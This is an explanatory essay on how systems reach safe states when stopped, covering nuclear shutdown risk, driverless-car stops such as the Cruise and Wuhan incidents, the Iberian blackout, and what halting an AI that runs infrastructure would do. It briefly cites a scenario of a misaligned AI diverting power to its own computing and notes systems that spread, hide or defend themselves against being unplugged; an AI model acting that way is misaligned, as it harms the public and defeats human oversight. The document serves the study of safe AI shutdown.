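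A typical trip therefore has less than about a one in a million chance of damaging the core. This upper limit applies only to trips in which everything else works.

The chance of core damage rises steeply when a stopped reactor loses something it needs. In February 1990, the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, already shut down, lost its outside power, and its diesel generators did not take over at once. The NRC estimated about a 1 in 2,500 chance that this would have led to core damage.

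### Accidents in reactors that were already shut down

A month after the Fort Calhoun event, a truck hit a power-line support in the switchyard of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and a reactor that was already shut down lost all AC power to its vital equipment. The NRC investigated and then reviewed shutdown safety across the industry. NRC staff concluded in *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) that plants had adequately protected the public, but traced most of the weaknesses they found to "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe.'"

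The staff collected 348 events, most of them since 1985, and found that people had caused more of them than equipment had. Human error accounted for about 60% of the 27 losses of shutdown cooling that they examined closely. They also estimated the probability that ten of the more serious events would lead to core damage, which ranged from one in a million to the 1 in 2,500 at Fort Calhoun. NRC warned that these estimates are very uncertain because they depend on how likely operators are to repair a failed system within 6 to 24 hours, and there was little evidence on which to base that likelihood.

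Much of the risk came from what people did to the reactor after stopping it. Crews often drain the cooling system of a pressurised water reactor until the main pipes are about half full, so that they can work on the steam generators. This leaves less water to absorb the heat, and the cooling pumps can suck in air and stop pumping. This happened at Diablo Canyon in California in 1987, and the water in the reactor boiled. In a study of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, about 71% of the shutdown risk arose while the system was partly drained and open to the air. Similarly, the steam barrier at Torrance failed because workers had reduced the steam to make a repair easier.

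The instruments were also designed mainly for a running plant. At many pressurised water reactors, the permanent water-level gauges were off scale or out of use during shutdown. At boiling water reactors, operators judged the water's temperature from that of the vessel wall, which works only if the water is circulating. When the water level was too low for circulation, some reactors heated up significantly while the reading stayed the same. Inspectors who visited 11 sites found that many had left important transformers unprotected from vehicles, although all the sites had concrete-filled pipes protecting fire hydrants a few feet away.

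The Seabrook study estimated the frequency of core damage at 4.5 in 100,000 per year from shutdown and 11 in 100,000 per year from full-power running, so shutdown contributed about 29% of the total. If the plant was shut down for less than 29% of the time, or about 15 weeks a year, an average hour of shutdown was more dangerous than an hour at full power. That average includes long maintenance outages with the system drained, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a reactor that has just tripped and still has all its water.

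The risk after shutdown also depends on timing. Analysts estimated that working with the system partly drained at the Surry plant in Virginia was about 60 times as risky during a maintenance outage, when decay heat was high, as during a refuelling outage, when it had become very low.

Later work has not removed the concern. NRC (2000) reported "a broad consensus" that accidents beginning at low power or during shutdown can account for a significant part of the total risk. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025) models such accidents separately from those that begin at full power.

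### Whether to stop when the cooling itself is faulty

A nuclear plant's licence limits how long the plant may run with a safety system out of order. If the crew can't repair the system in the time allowed, they must shut the reactor down. This makes sense for most faults, but it is less obviously right when the broken system removes decay heat, because shutting down creates the need for that system. NRC's *Issue 59* compared immediate shutdown with continued running for such a fault at a boiling water reactor.

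*Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (Mankamo, Kim and Samanta, 1993) gives the fullest answer. It applies a method developed for a Finnish plant, with adaptations, to the Grand Gulf reactor in Mississippi, and considers failures in two linked systems. The residual heat removal system takes decay heat out of the reactor, and the standby service water system carries that heat away and also cools other emergency equipment. Each system consists of parallel sets of equipment called trains.

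If the plant keeps running during the repair, its risk per hour is higher than usual but constant, so the total risk is that rate multiplied by the repair time. If the plant shuts down, the risk per hour jumps while the crew reduces power and switches between systems, then falls as the decay heat dies away. Running is safer for short repairs because it avoids the jump, but shutting down becomes safer once the repair takes longer than a break-even time, at which the two total risks are equal.

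| Failed equipment | Break-even repair time | Core damage per 100 million such failures, running on | Core damage per 100 million such failures, shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service water train | 3 days | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Two service water trains | 3 days | 45 | 96 |
| All three service water trains | 14 days | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| One heat removal train | 2 days | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Two heat removal trains | 6 days | 0.61 | 4.2 |

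In every row, shutting down is about two to seven times as risky as running on, because the repairs are short. Dividing each running-on figure by the corresponding yearly rate implies an average repair time of about half a day, well under every break-even time.

The advantage of keeping the reactor running is less certain than the table suggests. Mankamo and colleagues say the differences for service water may be within the method's uncertainty. They left out fires and floods, which may threaten a running plant more, and some valve errors specific to shutdown. With all service water lost, the risk per hour of running was about 3,600 times the normal level, so both choices were risky. The researchers' recommendations were not NRC policy.

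They advised deciding early, because a crew that spends three days on a repair, fails and then shuts down takes on both risks. For failures of two or three service water trains, they proposed using the first day to judge whether one train could be working by the end of the second day. If not, the plant should shut down immediately and reach cold shutdown within 12 hours instead of the 36 then allowed. They also warned against following the numbers mechanically. If the rules allowed more time for two failures than for one, operators running out of time on a single repair would have an incentive to declare a second failure.

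Operators of pressurised water reactors face the same choice when a reactor loses the auxiliary pumps that feed its steam generators. Mankamo's *Technical Specification Action Requirements for AFW System Failures* describes both continuing to run and shutting down as substantial risks then. The rules usually require an immediate shutdown after multiple failures, but in some cases they require the crew to repair one pump train immediately.

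Halting an AI that runs a plant's cooling and stopping the plant at the same time would put a newly installed fallback in charge during the riskiest hours of the shutdown. If the AI is not doing anything dangerous, it would probably be safer to hand over control first, check that the fallback is working, and then decide whether to stop the plant. If the reactor is in immediate danger, the crew should scram it without waiting, and the scram must not depend on the AI.

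### Hot or cold shutdown

A stopped reactor can be kept in more than one condition. In a boiling water reactor, hot shutdown means the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still above about 200 degrees Fahrenheit (93 degrees Celsius). In cold shutdown, the water is at or below that temperature. Cold shutdown sounds safer, and the industry's original operating rules usually required it for a plant with an unrepaired fault.

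The NRC's *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* (2005) calls the belief that cold shutdown is the safest condition "incorrect", and says that regulators and plant owners recognised this in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A cold reactor makes no steam, so it can't run steam-driven pumps like the one that cooled Unit 2 at Fukushima for almost three days. It relies instead on the shutdown cooling system, and the crew has to take the plant through more changes to reach cold shutdown and then return to power.

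The industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) proposed a change, TSTF-423, that lets boiling water reactors stay in hot shutdown while some faults are repaired. The fault must usually affect only one train, and the repair should take two or three days and never more than a week. The plant must also assess and manage the risk, and keep the time at high pressure short. For example, a plant with one or two faulty relief valves previously had 14 days to fix them before it had to go to hot and then cold shutdown. Under the change, it can stay in hot shutdown until the repair is finished. The NRC judged that the change would leave the overall risk the same or lower it.

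Mankamo and colleagues found that hot shutdown was the worst state to wait in when two service water trains had failed. The risk per hour was about twice that of cold shutdown, because events that can start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, are more frequent during hot shutdown. Grand Gulf also had an alternative cooling system, with a different water supply, that worked only when the reactor was cold. This is compatible with the previous finding because the two concern different faults. Staying hot avoids unnecessary changes when one train is broken and the others work, but when two are broken, the plant needs to reach a state in which its remaining equipment can cool it.

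Shorter outages were a motive as well as safety. TSTF's *Change in Technical Specifications End States (CE NPSD-1186)* gives "Shortens Outages" as the benefit of a similar change at another type of reactor. NRC (2007) proposed the same approach for a third type because cold shutdown may not be the lowest-risk option. In October 2006, the operator of the LaSalle plant in Illinois applied to adopt TSTF-423, and Sands, an NRC project manager, later sent it the approved amendments for both reactors.

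The NRC later narrowed the permission in its *Notice of Availability of the Proposed Models for Plant-Specific Adoption* (2011), which replaced the earlier version with one that no longer covers faults in the primary containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. The replacement also stops plants from using the new rules to enter hot shutdown during a startup while a fault remains.

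## Driverless cars and walking robots that stop where they are

A driverless car that can't finish its trip has seconds to decide where to stop, whereas a reactor crew has hours to decide whether to keep a stopped plant hot or cold. Once the car has stopped, it is unlikely to run into anything, but it can still be hit by the traffic moving around it.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, defines a minimal risk condition, the safe state for a driverless car, as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, has a similar definition and lists some reasons for abandoning a trip: the car has broken down, its driving system has failed, or it has left the conditions its designers planned for, such as a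 particular district or kind of weather.

These definitions require the stop to reduce risk, but they set no fixed limit on the risk that remains. A car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road can therefore qualify if driving on would have been worse. J3016 accepts a stop in the car's current path as well as a longer manoeuvre that takes it out of traffic or back to its depot. Neither definition sets a minimum time for which the stopped car must stay safe.

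In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations use the term "mitigated risk condition", according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by a vehicle-security company. The new term is more accurate, since a car with a serious fault may have no low-risk option. The rules don't automatically bind every country. Countries that have signed the agreement behind the global technical regulation, including the United States, can adopt all or part of it, or give written notice that they can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026).

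China's new national standard is more specific about where to stop. According to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a car that drives itself without a human on standby to turn on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

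### Stopping in lane, pulling over or driving on

The options differ in how much of the car still has to work.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the current lane | Brakes, steering and a planned path for the next few seconds | Traffic from behind, and a blocked road |
| Pull over | The same, plus sensors that cover the next lane and the roadside, and a map or camera view of somewhere to stop | A collision during the manoeuvre |
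| Drive on to a safer place | Nearly the whole driving system | The fault getting worse on the way |

A car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, stops in about seven seconds and 80 metres. A simple backup computer that has stored the last planned path can carry out this stop even if the main computer has failed. Pulling over takes longer, and the car must be able to detect hazards such as a cyclist coming up beside it.

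Remote staff can help when the car's sensors work but its software can't determine what to do. In most robotaxi services, they answer a question or suggest a route, and the car does the driving. This requires a data connection and an available staff member.

The best choice also depends on how long the car will be stopped. Pulling over is safer if the stop will last longer than m ÷ (a − b) minutes, where m is the risk of moving to the roadside, a is the risk per minute of standing in the lane, and b is the risk per minute of standing at the roadside. If the manoeuvre is as risky as five minutes in the lane, and the roadside is a tenth as dangerous as the lane, the break-even time is 5 ÷ 0.9, or about five and a half minutes. The car should stay in the lane if help will arrive sooner than that and move if help will take two hours, but it has to decide without knowing how long the wait will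 be.

### Cruise: a car that should have stayed still

Sometimes pulling over is the most dangerous thing a driverless car can do. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

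Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. The car then moved out of the way of traffic, as its designers intended it to do after a minor side impact. Nobody was on board who could get out and look. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

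California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after this kind of collision.

To address the same danger, a draft of the UN rules had cars respond to a collision by "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers. The Alliance objected that the rule seems to rely on such an agent being nearby, whereas emergency response times vary widely across the country. After a light bump on a fast road, the rule could leave passengers in a lane with moving traffic for a long time. Still, staying put is the better default when the car can't rule out that someone is underneath it. The harm from moving would be immediate and severe, while the danger from approaching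 traffic builds up over minutes and can be reduced with hazard lights.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A car that loses power can stand still, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections. If a robot's weight is centred 0.9 metres above the floor and it is leaning by one degree when the corrections stop, it will tip to 45 degrees in about a second and a half with its knees locked, and collapse sooner if they go limp. A 70-kilogram robot of this height releases up to about 600 joules as it falls, roughly the energy of a 10-kilogram weight dropped from six metres. It could fall on anyone close enough to press an emergency stop on its body.

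An immediate power cut, or category 0 stop, is a poor default for a balancing robot, which is safer if it sits or kneels before the power goes off. The software for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can either cut motor power at once or let the robot settle first. But the robot may not be able to settle on a staircase or while carrying something heavy, and waiting for it to settle is the wrong choice if its arm is crushing somebody.

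Most safety rules for industrial robots assume the machine won't topple over when it loses power. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", including legged robots and those that balance on wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025. If people halt the AI that plans such a robot's movements, something else has to keep the robot balanced until it is on the ground. The simplest solution is a separate balance controller that keeps running after the stop command.

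### Wuhan: at least 100 taxis stopped in traffic

The Chinese technology company Baidu operates hundreds of driverless taxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said the failure had affected at least 100 cars. Some had stopped on the city's ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights.

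One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer, and after about half an hour a recorded message cited a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. AP (2026) reports that other passengers were also afraid to get out, with vehicles passing on both sides.

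Some passengers reached help more easily than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger who read on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, waited ten, and then pressed the SOS button. Customer service answered within seconds and told the passenger to get out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

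Police said that nobody was injured, but Wang describes online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. A later article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that several drivers failed to avoid the stopped cars in time. The absence of injuries may have been partly luck.

The police said only that the cause was a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The later article states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Neither is an official finding. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation, but in July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's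 *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not explained the fault or its fix.

If the cars had only lost their connection, they could presumably still see, steer and brake. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, so at least that car could still move. A car in that condition should be able to pull over by itself. Stopping in the lane would be reasonable if help were likely to arrive within a few minutes, but the same fault had stopped many other cars, and they all needed help at once.

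The authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan, and three national agencies told local governments to review the safety of their own robotaxi programmes. In April, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that China had also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to other cities. Regulators completed the review in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again. A draft of the new national standard, completed that month, requires a car's onboard systems to handle a lost connection instead of leaving the problem to remote staff.

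The restart in Wuhan has been gradual. Residents saw the cars on the road again in early July, some with safety drivers. By August passengers could book rides in three outlying districts, though people in one of them struggled to get a car. In November local officials said that Apollo Go was testing on the roads of one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Baidu's updated terms of service list network faults and power failures among the known risks that passengers accept when they book, which may affect who pays for the next outage but won't help passengers stranded on a ring road.

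### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Many driverless cars operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm their assessment of the situation, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that answers were delayed. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

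An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can strand cars. Suppose that 500 cars each reach a dark junction every four minutes and ask for confirmation at one junction in ten, making 12.5 requests a minute. If each request takes half a minute to answer, seven staff can keep up, but five can answer only ten a minute, so a queue forms. It stops growing at about 100 cars, a fifth of the fleet, because waiting cars don't reach new junctions and send new requests. Each car that asks then waits about ten minutes, even though every car is working properly.

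Waymo suspended its service and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them to its depots in groups. It updated the software so that cars would have information about a regional power cut and could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, said it was looking into the incident.

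The software change reduces the number of questions but also removes some human checks, so the cars have to be right more often without help. Keeping more staff on call would preserve the checks but cost more.

### Why a fleet is different from a car

Driverless cars that break down independently barely disrupt a city's traffic. Suppose that each of 500 cars running around the clock stops in the road once every 1,000 hours and waits 20 minutes for help. That is about 12 stops a day, which block lanes for a total of four hours across the city. If 100 cars stop together for two hours, they block lanes for a total of 200 hours, as much as 50 days of independent breakdowns. They also delay the crews sent to move them, as well as ambulances and fire engines.

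Testing a single car won't reveal the danger of many cars stopping at once. A car that stops in its lane whenever it loses its connection might pass every safety test, since one stationary car is a manageable obstacle. Designers also have to look for anything that could cause a mass stoppage, such as a shared cloud service, a mobile network, a faulty software update or a limited pool of remote staff.

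If a company or government ordered a halt by switching off the driving software in every car at once, the result could look much like Wuhan, even if every car stopped exactly as designed. It would usually be safer to halt the fleet in stages, by refusing new bookings, letting cars finish their trips or find somewhere to park, and immediately stopping only those in danger. But a staged stop relies on the AI for several more minutes. If a bad update is making cars drive through red lights, stopping them all in their lanes may be the better choice. A separate, simpler controller that could bring each car to the roadside would make that choice easier, provided it didn't share the fault.

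### The crashes that stopping prevents

This doesn't mean that driverless cars should stop less readily. A car that keeps driving when it cannot reliably identify what its sensors detect may kill somebody, while the stops in Wuhan caused fear, delay and some collisions but no reported injuries.

The available safety data support cautious driving in general. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates of its cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found about 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury, although such crashes are so rare that the margin of error is wide. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times better than that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The company's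 claim is hard to assess without knowing which accidents Baidu counted or which drivers it used for comparison.

If driverless cars really are this much safer, taking them off the road also puts people at risk, because many of their passengers will travel with human drivers instead. The four-month suspension in Wuhan may have led to some accidents that Apollo Go's cars would have avoided. But a fleet that might stop again on an elevated road for an unknown reason is less safe than its past record suggests.

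Neither figure shows how many crashes the cars prevented or caused by stopping. Counting them would require records of each stop, including its location, its duration and any collision that followed. The UN rules may not produce those records. In April 2026, two months before the rules were adopted, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the draft required companies to report when a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place. Under that wording, a taxi that stopped as designed in the middle lane of a ring road would not count as a failure.

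## Power grids and other services that cannot be paused

A taxi company can halt its cars in stages while passengers find another way home, but an electricity grid has to keep running. It stores very little energy, so power stations have to generate electricity at the moment people use it. Operators can disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest, but stopping the whole grid means a blackout. A water supply can stop for longer because tanks and reservoirs hold a reserve, although a town can't wait long once they run low. People can safely halt an AI that runs a service like these only if something else is ready to take over.

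### Why supply has to match demand

Most large power stations contain heavy rotors that turn in step with one another. In Europe they produce alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the missing energy comes out of the rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If f is the frequency, P the missing power and E the energy stored in the rotors, the frequency falls each second by

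f × P ÷ 2E

Suppose the rotors store 120 gigawatt-seconds, enough to supply a 30-gigawatt (GW) grid for four seconds, and the grid loses 2.5 GW of generation. The frequency then falls by about 0.5 Hz per second (50 × 2.5 ÷ (2 × 120)). If nothing else changed, it would drop from 50 to 48 Hz in about four seconds.

When a power station stops, others increase their output. If that isn't enough, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers, which engineers call load shedding. A surplus of power, such as the one left when large data centres suddenly disconnect, raises the grid's frequency. Sometimes people have a little time to choose whom to disconnect. During the Texas freeze of 2021, operators had minutes to shed load or risk a blackout that could have left the state without power for months, according to the CleanTechnica opinion article *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn't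 Happening*.

A grid also has to keep its voltage within limits. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power plants and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Because excessive voltage damages equipment, power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage passes a set limit.

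### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026 and found that many weaknesses had combined to cause the blackout. The panel's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describe the blackout as the first of its kind because it began with excessive voltage.

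The trouble started about half an hour earlier, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Between 12:03 and 12:08, and again between 12:19 and 12:22, power swung across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand.

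The voltage then rose faster than they could respond.

| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect, and local networks draw more power, partly because rooftop panels trip | About 525 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
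| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| By 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses | |

The collapse was complete 27 seconds after the trip near Granada. By the time Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid, Spain had lost about 2.5 GW of generation, roughly a tenth of the country's load, which Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts at 25.6 GW. No generator in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18, and the country lost power because of what happened in Spain.

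### How protecting each plant brought down the grid

When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). This was below the 420 kV upper limit in most of Europe and well below the 435 kV that Spain allowed. However, protection can respond to the voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer. EPRI, an American research institute, explains in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that fast changes on the 400 kV side led to excessive voltage on the 220 kV side, which disconnected the plants.

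A trip like this makes sense for the owner because it may save an expensive transformer. But the plants behind the transformer had been absorbing reactive power. Once they disconnected, the voltage rose across the rest of the grid, and the next plants reached their own limits.

Spain's rules made the problem worse by requiring wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a plant generates 100 MW and absorbs 10 units of reactive power. If it reduces its output to 60 MW, it absorbs only 6 units, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more.

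The margin for error was also small. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the gap between the grid's upper limit and the voltage at which plants could disconnect was at most 5 kV. Some owners had set their protection to disconnect plants below the required voltage, and some plants disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reprints part of the final report. European rules for classifying incidents count a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

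Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation rather than for excessive voltage. It responds to low frequency, which is normally a sign of such a shortage. Disconnecting customers relieves the shortage but also reduces the load on the lines, which EPRI warns can make excessive voltage worse. It can also disconnect those customers' rooftop solar. The panel's simulations suggest that heavier rotors would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe, but that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

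While damping the earlier swings, operators had set the direct-current line to France to carry a fixed amount of power. So for about three seconds after the other lines had disconnected, it kept exporting electricity from the collapsing grid, adding to the shortage that was causing the collapse.

The operators could hardly have intervened in the last 27 seconds. They might have done more beforehand, and EPRI notes that they made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Software that checks the grid's security typically runs every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can change the grid before the next check. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review and have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's part. The panel also criticized the plants, since several large conventional generators met their reactive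 power targets less than 75% of the time.

The panel did not identify AI as a cause, but an order to halt an AI could produce a similar cascade. Suppose thousands of batteries and solar plants used one company's AI, and each disconnected as a precaution when the AI stopped responding. Each plant would be in a safe state, but the grid would lose them all at once. It would be better for each plant to stay connected under a simple local rule that supports the voltage, and to disconnect only if its own equipment is in danger. The panel similarly recommends that ordinary plants respond directly to voltage and use protection settings that grid operators have checked.

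### Restarting from a blackout

A power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. Some stations, often hydroelectric ones, can start without power from the grid, which engineers call a black start. Operators use the first station to energise a nearby line, connect some customers, then bring in another station, forming a small electrical island. Each block of customers they add is large compared with the island's total supply, so a misjudged step can make the frequency swing and shut everything down again. Before joining two islands, operators must match the voltage, the frequency and the timing of the alternating current.

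France and Morocco still had power and could help Spain restart its grid. According to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, operators re-energised a line from France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, then the link to Morocco at 13:04 and a second French line at 13:35. They extended the live grid inwards from the borders while hydroelectric stations elsewhere attempted black starts, which are restarts without power from the grid. Black starts failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, so operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring ones.

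Portugal began restoring power with black starts at two power plants, reconnected to Spain at 18:36, and had its grid fully back at 00:22. Spain's transmission grid took about 2,000 times as long to restore as it had taken to fail. It was back at about 04:00, and by 07:00 the country had restored 99.95% of demand, according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

Several things the restart depended on had also stopped. Voice communications failed at power plants and local network companies, although the national operators' systems kept working. Some black-start units were difficult to start. Solar and wind plants that nobody could control fed power into small islands and upset their balance. The panel wants realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint training for the companies involved, and communications that can run for 24 hours without outside power or public networks.

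France could help because its own grid was still working. If grid operators in several neighbouring countries relied on the same AI model and lost it together, a country whose grid collapsed might have no working grid next door to restart from. A careful halt would therefore go country by country, unless the AI was too dangerous to leave running anywhere.

### How far AI runs infrastructure today

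In the documented cases, AI in power grids, waterworks and industrial plants mostly advises people or adjusts targets for conventional controllers. Direct control is less common and usually covers a single unit. This difference determines what happens when someone halts the AI.

| What the AI does | Example | What happens when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Advises operators | Predicting when a generator will fail, or ranking alarms | Equipment keeps running, but operators lose information |
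| Adjusts set-points, the targets that ordinary controllers try to hold | Choosing the temperature for a process | The last target may stay in force after conditions have changed |
| Controls equipment directly | Moving valves in a chemical plant | Something else has to take over at once |

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. According to the guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically run close to the equipment, where they are used to find faults, forecast maintenance and recommend actions. Large language models typically run in business systems, on data copied out of the plant.

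Some controllers now run small trained models themselves, for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. Suppliers are also building AI into their devices, including models that predict a grid's frequency. The agencies compiled these examples a year ago and included both established and possible uses, so the examples don't show how common each use is today.

The clearest example of direct control comes from Japan, where Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning system run part of a chemical plant for 35 days in 2022. ENEOS Materials later deployed the technology. The AI worked through the plant's main control system, and separate safety systems could still shut down the equipment. Running part of a plant is a much smaller task than running a whole refinery or a national grid, but the example shows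 that companies will give AI direct control when they can limit it to one unit.

The risk in the middle row of the table is less obvious. When an AI stops adjusting a plant's set-points, the plant looks normal at first because conventional controllers keep holding the last values they received. On a hot afternoon, however, a target that suited the morning may push the equipment towards a limit. As with the direct-current line to France, a fixed instruction can remain in force after the conditions that justified it have changed. A fallback for set-points should therefore include a time limit on the AI's last values and conservative values that the plant can move to.

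### Does dependence make an AI too costly to halt?

Officials at the UK's Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" His *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug. Most concern a system that spreads, hides or defends itself, but dependence is a problem even if the AI obeys every command. Removing a system that many people rely on causes collateral damage, which is a reason not to remove it. The people who would be harmed also have a reason to oppose the decision, so Sourbut asks who the "we" in the question is.

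Sourbut expects this kind of damage to cause the most immediate difficulties in unplugging AI, and thinks emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as economic need. The essay suggests either avoiding dependence on unproven systems or planning in advance how to relieve the harm from shutting one down.

Perez describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI that allocates energy diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. People halt the AI, but the plants take several days to recover, and there is no other supply in the meantime. Perez notes that part of this has already happened without AI. In early September 2026, a bacterial bloom in the sea shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

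The scenario is a better argument for keeping a reserve of water than against halting the AI. The harm comes from what the AI did before the halt, and leaving it running would only prolong the shortage. The country's dependence on the AI would be a reason to hesitate if the AI were running the plants well while doing something dangerous elsewhere, because halting it would then cut off the water supply unless another controller could run the plants.

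One reply is that another controller can usually take over from a halted AI, because most industrial AI sits on top of older automation. Without the AI, the ordinary controllers still regulate temperatures and flows, operators have their screens and alarms, and independent safety systems can shut down the equipment. On this view, halting an AI in a chemical plant today would make the plant somewhat less efficient but have little other effect.

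Halting an AI-run system probably leaves it in a safe state in most current deployments, but not always when people depend on continuous service. A safety system usually protects a plant by stopping it. That is enough for a chemical unit whose product can wait, but stopping a waterworks cuts off the water supply. In Spain, protection systems protected the power plants but left people without power.

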